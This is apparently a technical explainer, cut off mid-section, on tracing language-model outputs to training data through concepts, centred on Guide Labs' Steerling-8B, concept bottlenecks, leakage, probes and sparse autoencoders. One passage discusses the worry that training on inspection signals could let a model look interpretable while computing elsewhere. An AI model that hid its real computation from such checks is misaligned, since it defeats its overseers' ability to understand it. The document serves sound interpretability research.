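# Tracing a language model's words to its training data through concepts: methods and limits

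## What it means to trace a word to training data

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that tries to link a model's output to items in the data it learned from. For a language model, a program that writes by predicting text, that data is a huge collection of web pages, papers, reference works and code. The question is usually where the model got a particular sentence. A reader who wants to check a fact needs a different answer from an engineer who wants to find the documents from which the model learned something false.

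Some recent work uses concepts to trace a model's words to its training data. A concept here is a human-readable topic, tone or style, such as "US presidents" or "wordplay", paired with a direction or variable inside the model. This approach breaks each generated word down into contributions from concepts, then uses the model's concept-based representation of its output to look for training text that covers similar concepts. Guide Labs, a company co-founded by the MIT graduate Julius Adebayo, built its model Steerling-8B this way and released it in February 2026, promising that readers could trace any word it wrote. The meaning of that promise depends on what "trace" means, which in turn depends on what training does to text.

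### From training text to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which Steerling-8B has about eight billion. During training, a program hides a token in real text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible token for the gap. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the hidden token more probable. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

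Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for". It assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The penalty for a guess, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token $y$:

$$L = -\log p(y)$$

If the text goes on with "all", the loss is about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is about 2.53, and the correction will be larger. Calculus supplies the gradient $\nabla L$, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and the program takes a short step downhill:

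$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\eta$ for the size of the step. (Steerling-8B learns to fill gaps inside a block of text, where most models only ever continue from the left. The loss has the same form.)

When the trained model writes, it turns the text so far into a hidden state, a vector $h$ of numbers at each position. The model also holds one vector $W_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives that token's score, its logit:

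$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y$$

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $p(y) = e^{\ell_y} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, and the program draws a token from them. After "Abraham Lincoln was the", the token "16" is likely to be drawn if its logit is high relative to those of "first", "son" and about a hundred thousand other tokens. Steerling-8B adds a stage before the logits that splits the hidden state $h$ into concepts, so each logit is a sum of the concepts' contributions.

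Training keeps no record of sources. Each step adds a small correction to the same shared parameters, and the next step starts from the result. The finished model is a running total, and someone who knows only that a column of figures adds up to 41 cannot recover the figures. Many tokens contribute to this total. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion of them, roughly 170 for every parameter. Even a complete log of the corrections would not be enough to trace a word to its sources, because the size and direction of each correction depended on all the ones before it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, states that the parameters "do not link back to the training data by default".

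Tracing an output to training data requires keeping the training text, or an index of it, outside the model and working out the connection afterwards. A chatbot that searches the web can cite the pages it found because the program records which pages it added to the model's input just before the answer. By contrast, the model was trained on its training text months earlier, and each piece of that text left only a contribution to the weights, combined with the contributions of all the others.

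### Two outputs to trace

The sentence "Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president" states a fact that a web-scale corpus will contain in many wordings.

The second output is a joke: "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked the early 2023 version of ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten differently worded requests and a new conversation each time. They collected 1,008 jokes. The scarecrow joke was the most common, appearing 140 times, and 25 jokes made up about 90% of the total. All 25 already existed, and an ordinary internet search found them in the same wording.

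In one sense, that settles where the scarecrow came from. But the joke appears on many pages, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training data, and the search could not show which copies, if any, led the model to repeat it so often. The search also doesn't explain why the model produced a pun when asked for a joke.

### Four meanings of "this came from that passage"

The word "attribution" has long had more than one meaning. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) groups these meanings into two families. Corroborative attribution compares the content of an output with the content of a source. Contributive attribution measures how much a training source mattered to the model that produced the output. For tracing through concepts, it helps to distinguish four narrower meanings: match, similarity, support and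 influence. Four invented passages, all imagined as part of a model's training data, show how much these can differ for the Lincoln sentence.

**Match** means that a passage contains the same words as the output. Suppose the training data includes the minutes of a chess club:

> The first member named after Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president of the club, and he gave us our clocks.

The passage contains all six words of the output, in order, but has nothing to do with the White House. Matching is the easiest of the four relations to verify, since a computer can do it exactly, but it carries the least meaning. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which finds verbatim matches in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text within seconds. They warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, a model writing in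 the manner of Tolkien produced "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the phrase in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. The model may have learned the phrase there, but it could equally have learned it from other texts that contain it.

**Similarity** means that a passage's vector is close to the output's vector. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, and texts on related subjects tend to have vectors close to one another.

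> James Buchanan, a Pennsylvanian, was the 15th president of the United States.

This does not mention Lincoln, but it has the same form and subject as the Lincoln sentence, so most encoders would probably place the two close together. Similarity also depends on the encoder, so a different one may rank the passages differently. A search for the ten nearest passages always returns ten, even if the training data contains nothing relevant.

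**Support** means that a passage states or implies what the output asserts. An auction catalogue could do it:

> Lot 212 is a walnut desk with one replaced leg. Fifteen men held the presidency before Abraham Lincoln, and the vendor owns a letter from each.

A reader can deduce the number sixteen from this passage, but most of it concerns furniture and a letter collection, and an encoder may well classify it under those topics. Support doesn't depend on which model produced the output. As Worledge and colleagues point out, the same sources would corroborate the same output from a different model, and they need not come from the training data. A fact-checker wants this relation, but it is of little use to the engineer, because a page that proves a sentence true does not explain why the model wrote it. The scarecrow joke barely has support in this sense, since it asserts nothing that anyone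 would look up.

**Influence** means that the output would have been more or less likely had the model learned from the same data without the passage. Consider a roadside notice:

> Abe's Diner, exit 16, will close for Presidents' Day.

If someone trained the model again without the diner's notice and found "16th" a little less probable after Lincoln's name, that would show the notice had influence. We can only suppose this result, because reading the notice doesn't reveal how it changed the model's eight billion parameters. This is the main difference between influence and the other three relations. A reader can judge match and support by comparing the two texts, and an encoder can score their similarity. The passages about the chess club, Buchanan and the desk may also have had some influence, and nothing in their wording rules it out.

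Measuring influence also requires deciding what counts as a change. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the loss from a change in the meaning of the output. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source leads the model to answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source counts as contributing to the meaning, because the answer is no longer precise. If the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", the source does not count, because the meaning is the same, even though the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot.

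*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) estimated which of about 365 million training passages most influenced an eight-billion-parameter model's answers to factual prompts. Many of the top passages stated the fact. Others seemed to help by making a name, a common entity or a type of relation more familiar to the model. The influence method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact, than BM25, an old search formula that counts shared words and doesn't use the model. Influence and factual support aligned more closely as models got larger and trained on more text, but a gap remained at eight billion parameters.

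Later experiments have given mixed results on the first half of that finding. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found that methods built to estimate influence beat BM25 at tracing facts, and attributed the earlier results to tests in which question and source shared too many words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues taught models invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. BM25 did well again, because the invented names were distinctive, and several influence methods did badly. Yu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results across studies to test collections that differ in many ways at once. That seems right, so a success rate for "tracing" needs to be reported with the relation the test measured and the sort of data it used.

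Repetition causes a further difficulty for both running examples. If one page that calls Lincoln the 16th president were deleted from the training data, the model would almost certainly still produce the sentence, because so many other pages state the same fact. Each page's influence, measured separately, is therefore close to zero, though deleting all of them may well make the sentence disappear. The question of which passage the sentence came from may have no good answer, even when it is obvious which body of text it came from.

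### What Guide Labs promised, and what it later claimed

Guide Labs' release announcement of 23 February, *Steerling-8B* (2026), introduced the first interpretable model able to trace "any token it generates" to the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to its training data. The company wrote that this training data "drove the output", which is a claim about influence. The accompanying demonstration was more modest, with a panel showing how the concepts in a piece of output were distributed across broad sources such as ArXiv and Wikipedia.

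Tim Fernholz of TechCrunch, whom MIT News quotes, took the promise at face value and wrote that one could trace every token back to "its origins in the LLM's training data". His article extended the idea to the facts that a model cites and to its understanding of humour. A good search might find the passages that support a cited fact, but an understanding of humour is a general ability, presumably learned from a vast amount of text, and it is hard to imagine which document would count as its origin.

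In March, Guide Labs showed actual passages in a blog post, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The post described tracing outputs to the specific documents that "shaped" them, and gave each retrieved document a score between 0 and 1 for semantic closeness. One example paired the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" with a page called "Everything You Need to Know About Abraham Lincoln". The page is a reasonable match for similarity, since it is also about an American president. But it does not support the sentence about Obama, and a closeness score is not evidence that the page influenced that sentence. The post nevertheless concluded that model behaviour can be traced to "specific training influences".

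The technical paper that followed is much more careful. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define training data attribution as retrieving examples whose representations resemble that of the output, and they write, "We do not claim training influence". They make no such claim because establishing influence would mean approximating how the model would have turned out with different training data, and they consider the standard calculation intractable at their scale. They describe their retrieval as a scalable proxy for influence, "rather than a faithful or causal account".

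This is a defensible retreat from "drove the output". The announcement also referred to any token, whereas the paper's retrieval works on chunks of a few sentences. That is sensible, since nobody could name the source of the word "was" in the Lincoln sentence. But someone who reads only the paper's abstract or the company's website will still come away with the February claim. The abstract states without qualification that Steerling-8B attributes its output to training data, and on the website, Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* advertises "full training data traceability".

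Steerling-8B's breakdown of a logit into concept contributions is algebraically exact, but its link from an output to training passages is not. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval scores do not come from the computation that produced the output. When both appear on one screen, readers can easily assume that the link is as exact as the breakdown.

Tracing an output therefore has to start with choosing one of the four meanings, because the choice determines what counts as a correct answer. The next steps are to find the concepts that contributed to the tokens in question and to search or score the training data for passages. These passages are only candidates until a test shows that they have the chosen relation to the output. For influence, the test requires changing the training data or finding a good substitute for doing so. The last step is to state which relation was found,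 so that readers do not mistake a page that merely resembles the Lincoln sentence for its source.

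## Finding which concepts produced a token

The stage that splits Steerling-8B's hidden state into concepts is called a concept bottleneck. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced such bottlenecks for classifiers in 2020. A bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird has a red breast and a thin bill, then name the species from those estimates alone, so a person can see which features led to "robin".

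A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no list will cover everything people write about. Steerling-8B therefore combines about 33,000 known concepts with about 100,000 unknown ones, and keeps a residual for whatever neither group captures. Finding the concepts behind a token then requires only arithmetic, but showing that a concept's name describes the effect of its number is much harder.

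### Labelling eleven billion chunks

Training the known concepts requires labelled text, and no existing list of concepts was broad enough for web-scale data. Madsen and colleagues built one with a system called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks. Each chunk consists of whole sentences and ends once it reaches 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). An off-the-shelf language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote short tags for each chunk's subject, purpose and tone. The tags for a chunk about a fishing trip in a Pokémon cartoon included "anime", "lighthearted" and "lure-use".

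This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. An encoder turned each distinct tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same group. The team discarded about 17,000 groups that the Mistral model rated incoherent. The same model wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final vocabulary has 33,732 concepts, including some from short fixed lists for tone, demographic references and safety-related content.

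Guide Labs then trained a smaller program, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and used it to label the whole corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B therefore learned from the annotator's predictions. The Mistral model again scored these predictions, this time on 597,000 chunks the annotator had not seen. They averaged 2.94 on a five-point relevance scale, where 2 means weakly or tangentially present and 3 means moderately present. Madsen and colleagues count any score of 2 or more as a success because they preferred a marginal label to a missing one. On small samples from the earlier stages, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model's. So the labels are usually reasonable, but a chunk labelled "US presidents" may mention a president only in passing.

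### From the hidden state to a logit

At each position, a small network called the known head takes the hidden state $h$ and gives every known concept $i$ an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a vector $K_i$, which the model learns during training and which stays the same for every text. The model multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results. An unknown head does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$:

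$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the residual. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a token $y$ splits into the same parts:

$$\ell_y = \ell_{\text{known}} + \ell_{\text{unknown}} + \ell_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is $\hat{k}$ multiplied by the token's output vector $W_y$, and the other two terms come from $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way.

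A single known concept adds $k_i \, (K_i^{\top} W_y)$ to the logit of token $y$. For example, if "US presidents" has an activation of 0.8 just before "16" in the Lincoln sentence, and the dot product of its vector and the output vector for "16" is 1.5, the concept adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the logit of "16".

That does not explain why the model wrote "16", because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the product for "15" is also 1.5, the concept adds 1.2 to that logit too. It then makes both numbers more likely relative to "banana", but does not favour Lincoln's number over Buchanan's. Explaining "16" also requires the contributions to the other candidate tokens.

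Every concept vector also has some product with every token, even unrelated ones. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the concept "academic and commercial publishing" lowers the logits of "problem" and "breakpoints", so simply subtracting the concept made those words more likely. To keep the list of contributions manageable, they later restricted the sum to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position.

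The unknown concepts have no names at first. To name one, Guide Labs lists the tokens whose logits the concept's vector raises most and looks for a theme (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). It found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. On the company's own measure of coherence, unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. The two groups' scores overlapped a lot, so some unknown concepts are probably easier to interpret than some known ones.

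### What the four losses reward

Training adjusts the whole model to reduce four losses at once. The first is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong token, computed from the bottleneck's output. The second, the concept loss, compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels.

An Atlas label applies to a whole chunk, while activations belong to single tokens. To compare them, the program treats each activation $k_{c,t}$ as the probability that concept $c$ is present at token $t$, and computes the probability that it is present at least once:

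$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

The product runs over the hidden tokens in the chunk, which the model has to fill in. Suppose there are four. An activation of 0.9 on one token and 0 on the others gives 0.9 for the chunk. An activation of 0.44 on all four gives $1 - 0.56^4$, which is also about 0.9. With 150 hidden tokens, an activation of only 0.015 on each would give almost the same result. The concept loss is almost the same in all three cases, so the label "US presidents" doesn't indicate whether the concept belongs on "Abraham", on "16" or on the full stop.

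The model therefore learns where to place concepts mostly by being trained to predict tokens. The placement may be sensible, but it isn't checked against labels. Guide Labs later labeled about 400 million tokens individually, but used them to teach the model to respond when someone injects a concept, and switched the concept loss off during those training phases.

For this reason, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over a chunk before ranking the concepts. The company's chat product does much the same, letting a user click on a chunk of the answer to see its concepts (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). Working with chunks suits the labels, which also apply to whole chunks.

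The third loss, the reconstruction loss, trains the unknown head to output the part of the hidden state that the known concepts don't account for. The program uses the Atlas labels to work out what the known part should be, subtracts it from the hidden state, and penalises any difference between the remainder and the unknown head's output. A closer match leaves a smaller residual. The fourth, the independence loss, penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts. Without it, both parts could contain the same information, and the division of credit between them would be arbitrary.

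### How much of the logit the concepts cover

To summarise how far predictions depend on the residual, Madsen and colleagues divide the size of the known and unknown terms by the size of all three:

$$\frac{|\ell_{\text{known}}| + |\ell_{\text{unknown}}|}{|\ell_{\text{known}}| + |\ell_{\text{unknown}}| + |\ell_{\text{residual}}|}$$

They call this "concept contribution", but "coverage" is a clearer name because the value is a share for the whole module and not the amount that one concept adds.

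Suppose that the known concepts add 2.1 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts 3.4 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 6.0. Coverage is 5.5/6.0, or 92%, but the known concepts supply only 35 of those percentage points. The other 57 come from the unknown concepts, which the model formed without labels.

If the three terms are +5, −4 and +1, coverage is 9/10, or 90%, because the formula ignores signs. But the logit is only 2, and the residual of +1 supplies half of it. Concepts can also cancel each other inside the known term, where one may add 6 and another subtract 4. So even when average coverage is high, the residual can decide the outcome for individual tokens.

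Even the exactness of the sum is less informative than it sounds. The residual is by definition whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, so adding everything back together always returns the original hidden state:

$$\hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

This holds for any concepts. If we replaced all the concept vectors with random ones, the known and unknown terms in the first example might become −1.3 and 0.2. The residual would then be 7.1, and the total would still be 6.0. Coverage would fall to about 17%, so it does detect this failure, but it can't detect wrong names. If someone swapped the labels "US presidents" and "marine biology", every contribution and coverage figure would stay the same, but the explanation of the Lincoln sentence would no longer make sense.

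An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), gave a stronger guarantee that the model used its concepts. Its bottleneck passed only the known and unknown parts to the output layer, so the model could write well only by using its concepts. Now that the residual is back in the sum, good writing is no longer evidence that the model uses its concepts, and other evidence is needed.

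### Evidence that the concepts do the work

Guide Labs' reply is that training discourages the model from relying on the residual. The reconstruction loss shrinks it, and dropout randomly blanks part of it during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, a shorter second phase on selected data. Madsen and colleagues measured the results after each of the three stages of training, the last of which taught the model to follow instructions:

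| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Fit of concept vectors to their names (1–5) | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

Coverage rose at every stage, but at the end the residual still made up about 11% of the total size of the terms, more than the phrase "small correction term" in the Guide Labs code documentation suggests. Coverage also depends on engineering choices. In a smaller test model, compressing the unknown vectors to save memory cut coverage from about 0.90 to 0.80, with no loss on benchmarks.

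The independence loss rose by 85% in post-training. The paper's text mistakenly describes this as a decrease, but Madsen and colleagues correctly conclude that the known and unknown concepts now overlap more. They suggest that the concepts in an assistant's answers may differ from those in the user's questions, which makes prediction harder. The overlap weakens claims like the 35-point one more than claims like the 92-point one, because credit can move between "US presidents" and some unnamed concept without changing the total.

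A more direct test is to remove the residual altogether. Guide Labs did this to the finished model and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is decent evidence that most of what the model needs for those benchmarks passes through the two concept groups. But the test doesn't separate the contributions of named and unnamed concepts, and benchmark accuracy may not reflect changes in the wording of longer text.

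Training a model without a residual from the start had a much larger effect. When Madsen and colleagues did this with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, coverage was 100% by construction, but accuracy fell. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, it settled at about 0.31, against 0.36 with the residual. Since guessing gives 0.25, the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The two experiments are compatible, because a finished model may no longer need much from a residual that helped it learn, and the two models also differed in size. Still, the concepts alone were not enough for learning to write, at least at that scale.

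**Steering** tests whether concept vectors have the effects their names suggest. An experimenter adds a concept's vector to the model's hidden states as it generates text, then checks whether the text moves towards the concept. Madsen and colleagues did this for 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model score each text for the presence of the concept and for quality, each from 0 to 2. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

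| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Without steering, the concepts hardly ever appeared, so the vectors caused the rise to 1.072. But steering made the text worse, and describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance between concept expression and text quality. Roughly a third of the concepts in the pretrained model never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the experimenters steered, which makes the vectors for those concepts a poor basis for an explanation.

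Mid-training raised the scores, partly because Guide Labs had begun to train for them. One added loss rewarded the model for activating an injected concept, and another for producing words typical of it. This makes steering more useful as a control but weaker as evidence about explanations, because the model has now been trained on what the test measures. Steering also shows what a concept can do when amplified, whereas a trace needs to establish what the concept did in a particular unsteered sentence.

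Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes an intervention that tests a concept's effect on a token by removing the concept's contribution at the bottleneck. If the residual stays fixed, the token's logit changes by exactly that contribution. If the program recomputed the residual afterwards, the residual would absorb the removed contribution and the logit would not change. This test establishes the effect of the concept's vector on the token, but not whether the vector is named correctly.

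### Whether the names are right

Madsen and colleagues tested the Atlas names on people. For each concept they listed its "lifted" words, which are unusually common in chunks with that label. The measure divides a word's frequency in those chunks by its frequency overall:

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "inauguration" is 1 in every 1,000 words in chunks about US presidents and 1 in every 100,000 elsewhere, its lift is about 100.

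In the first phase, nine people saw only the lifted words for 100 concepts drawn from all parts of the library. They made up a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept, giving an average of 3.52. They found a clear concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27%, and none or mostly noise in 17%.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names by other participants 3.50. Names borrowed from other concepts averaged less, at 2.72 for concepts with a similar name and 2.08 for neighbours in the library's subject hierarchy. In a direct comparison, an Atlas name beat a human one with probability 0.62.

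The study is well designed, particularly because participants had to find a concept themselves before anyone saw the machine's answer. It gives good reason to think that the Mistral model names word lists at least as well as people do. But 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the library, and the participants never read the chunks. More importantly, the study tested whether names fit the labelled text. It did not involve Steerling-8B, and a model trained on well-named labels can still learn something other than what the names describe.

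The last row of the earlier table concerns the model itself. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens that its vector raises most and had the Mistral model rate how well they match the concept's name. The scores lie between 3 (a partial match with significant noise) and 4 (a match with minor noise). So a typical concept vector favours roughly the right words, though the ratings don't assess when the concept becomes active.

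The concept loss does cover this, but its low value of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model finds the right concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The annotator predicted about eight concepts per chunk in its held-out sample. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Figures for how often the model finds the right concepts would be much more informative.

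### Concept leakage

A concept can predict its label accurately and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team helps it predict that a person is male. Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, and may well raise it, so ordinary performance tests don't detect it.

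*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the problem in terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ leaks information about the target $Y$ when it reveals more than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

A concept's activation can also leak information about other concepts. Continuous activations make this easy because later layers can use the difference between 0.71 and 0.74, even though the true label records only whether the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes interventions less useful, since changing the concept changes whatever other information it carries. One remedy is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before the model uses it.

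Steerling-8B uses continuous activations, and a language model's target is the next token. Slight activations of a dozen irrelevant concepts could together raise the logit of "16" after Lincoln's name. Each contribution would be exact and part of the computation, but a reader who saw "courtroom procedure" and "walnut furniture" among the listed concepts would not learn why the model wrote the number.

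Madsen and colleagues recognise this risk. Their main defence is to replace the model's own activations with the Atlas labels for part of training, so that the token loss can't push the activations towards hidden uses. They did this at every step early on, reduced it to half the time during pretraining, and phased it out in mid-training. In a test on the smaller model, they phased the labels out earlier, during pretraining. Benchmark results stayed the same, but the fit between vectors and names stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. Leakage would produce this kind of failure, which benchmarks don't reveal. The full model kept its fit score of about 3.8 after they removed the labels in mid-training, which is reassuring, though the score only concerns the words that each vector favours.

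*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which retrains image classifiers after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. A model that still classifies well must be passing the information through the concept layer in some other way. The paper reports strong leakage of this kind in an existing design, LF-CBM, whose final layer reads the class from continuous activations, and no sign of it in its own design. Guide Labs could run a similar test on a small version of Steerling-8B. If a model trained on shuffled Atlas labels wrote as well and had the same coverage as one trained on the correct labels, then writing quality and coverage would not be evidence that the labels constrain what the concepts mean.

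Leakage scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can get a low score by making little use of its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several designs on leakage, which is how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a probabilistic one 0.1084. The lowest score, 0.0017, went to a design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Steerling-8B's residual can similarly bypass the concepts, so a low leakage score would need to come with high coverage.

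Plant and Guo's demonstration of Clarity shows how hard leakage is to recognise from examples. They asked for a description of a computer scientist and got one that was very male-centred. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. This could mean that the concept legitimately covers nouns such as "man", or that it picked up information about gender that its name doesn't mention, much as with "young".

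### The objection that the model only looks interpretable

Soon after the release, a post about Guide Labs' announcement appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. It objected to the use of concept labels in training, calling this an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce good signals while its real computation happens elsewhere, in which case the listed concepts might have no causal effect on its decisions.

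The last part is wrong about the bottleneck Madsen and colleagues describe, because the concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces the logit, so changing one changes the output. The training also gave the model no obvious incentive to hide anything, since Guide Labs trained it to recognise topics in text and did not penalise it for thoughts that a monitor flagged.

But the objection is correct about the scores. The concept loss and the independence loss are used both to train the model and to measure its success, and the reconstruction loss pushes coverage up. Madsen and colleagues present the fit between vectors and names as the exception, because no loss directly trained it. That was true in pretraining, but in mid-training they added the loss that rewards an injected concept for producing its typical words, which is very close to what the judge rates. Good scores show that training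 achieved its targets, but they are weak evidence that a person who reads the concept names will correctly understand why the model wrote a sentence. Leakage is the most likely reason that the names could mislead a reader despite good scores.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders for ordinary models

Most models have no concept bottleneck, so researchers look for concepts after training. The simplest tool is a **probe**, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states and predicts whether a concept is present. A researcher could collect hidden states from texts about presidents and texts about other things, then train the probe to distinguish the two groups. A linear probe also gives a direction $w$ in the space of hidden states.

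With that direction, a researcher can split the logit exactly by dividing the final hidden state into the part along $w$ and the rest, then multiplying each by $W_y$. The two contributions add up to the logit, as they do in Steerling-8B and for the same reason. But Steerling-8B was trained with its concept vectors in place, whereas an ordinary model may not use the direction that the probe found.

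A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about presidents, but not that the model uses it. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes succeeded even on randomised text representations, and others in which probes found information that the model did not use. Researchers can reduce this problem by limiting the probe's size, or by erasing the direction and checking whether the output changes. Each probe also covers only the concept that someone thought to look for.

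A **sparse autoencoder** looks for many concepts at once and needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, of which it may use only a few at a time:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, hoping that these will match the concepts the model uses. A person or another language model then names each feature from the texts that activate it. If the autoencoder is applied to the final hidden state, the same multiplication as before gives each feature's contribution to a logit, with the reconstruction error as the residual. Researchers often apply it to a middle layer instead, but later layers can then transform a feature in ways that a single multiplication doesn't capture.

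*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features when the answer is known. The researchers built artificial hidden states by adding together about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier setting where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find the true features, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee that they have.

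They then turned to real hidden states, mainly from the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows the true features of these states, so they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they had restricted. Some had fixed random directions, others had random activation patterns, and others could move only slightly from a random start. If the standard tests measure real discovery, the restricted versions should do much worse. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how interpretable the features are, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing specific facts by editing features.

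This shows that those tests can't establish that the model really uses a feature. If a researcher finds an "American presidents" feature active in the Lincoln sentence, its convincing name and its effect when edited are weaker evidence than they seem. The result doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, though. Even the restricted versions trained some of their parts, and a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length.

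Madsen and colleagues cite this result as a reason to build concepts into the model. Their argument is fair for the known concepts, whose meanings come from labels, but weaker for the unknown ones. The model forms those without labels, and Guide Labs names them afterwards from the tokens they make more likely, much as researchers name the features of an autoencoder. The unknown concepts do take part in the computation, but their names may still be wrong. Guide Labs could use the random baseline here too, by training a small model whose unknown vectors stay fixed at random values and measuring how far coverage and steering scores fall. If they hardly fell, high scores on the real model would give little reason to trust the names of its unknown concepts, which supplied 3.4 of the 6.0 in the worked example.

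## Retrieving training passages that match or resemble the output

A list of concepts contains no training text, so finding passages that may have contributed to an output requires a separate search of the training data. The kind of search that takes the least computation looks for the same words. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its models. Steerling-8B instead searches for passages with a similar meaning. Exact matching is cruder, but anyone can check its results by reading them.

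### Exact-match search

Reading trillions of tokens for every phrase in an answer would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues built a sorted index of the training text in advance. The index lists in dictionary order every suffix of the text, which is the string of words from a given position to the end. This puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side. The program finds a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and keeping the half that contains the phrase.

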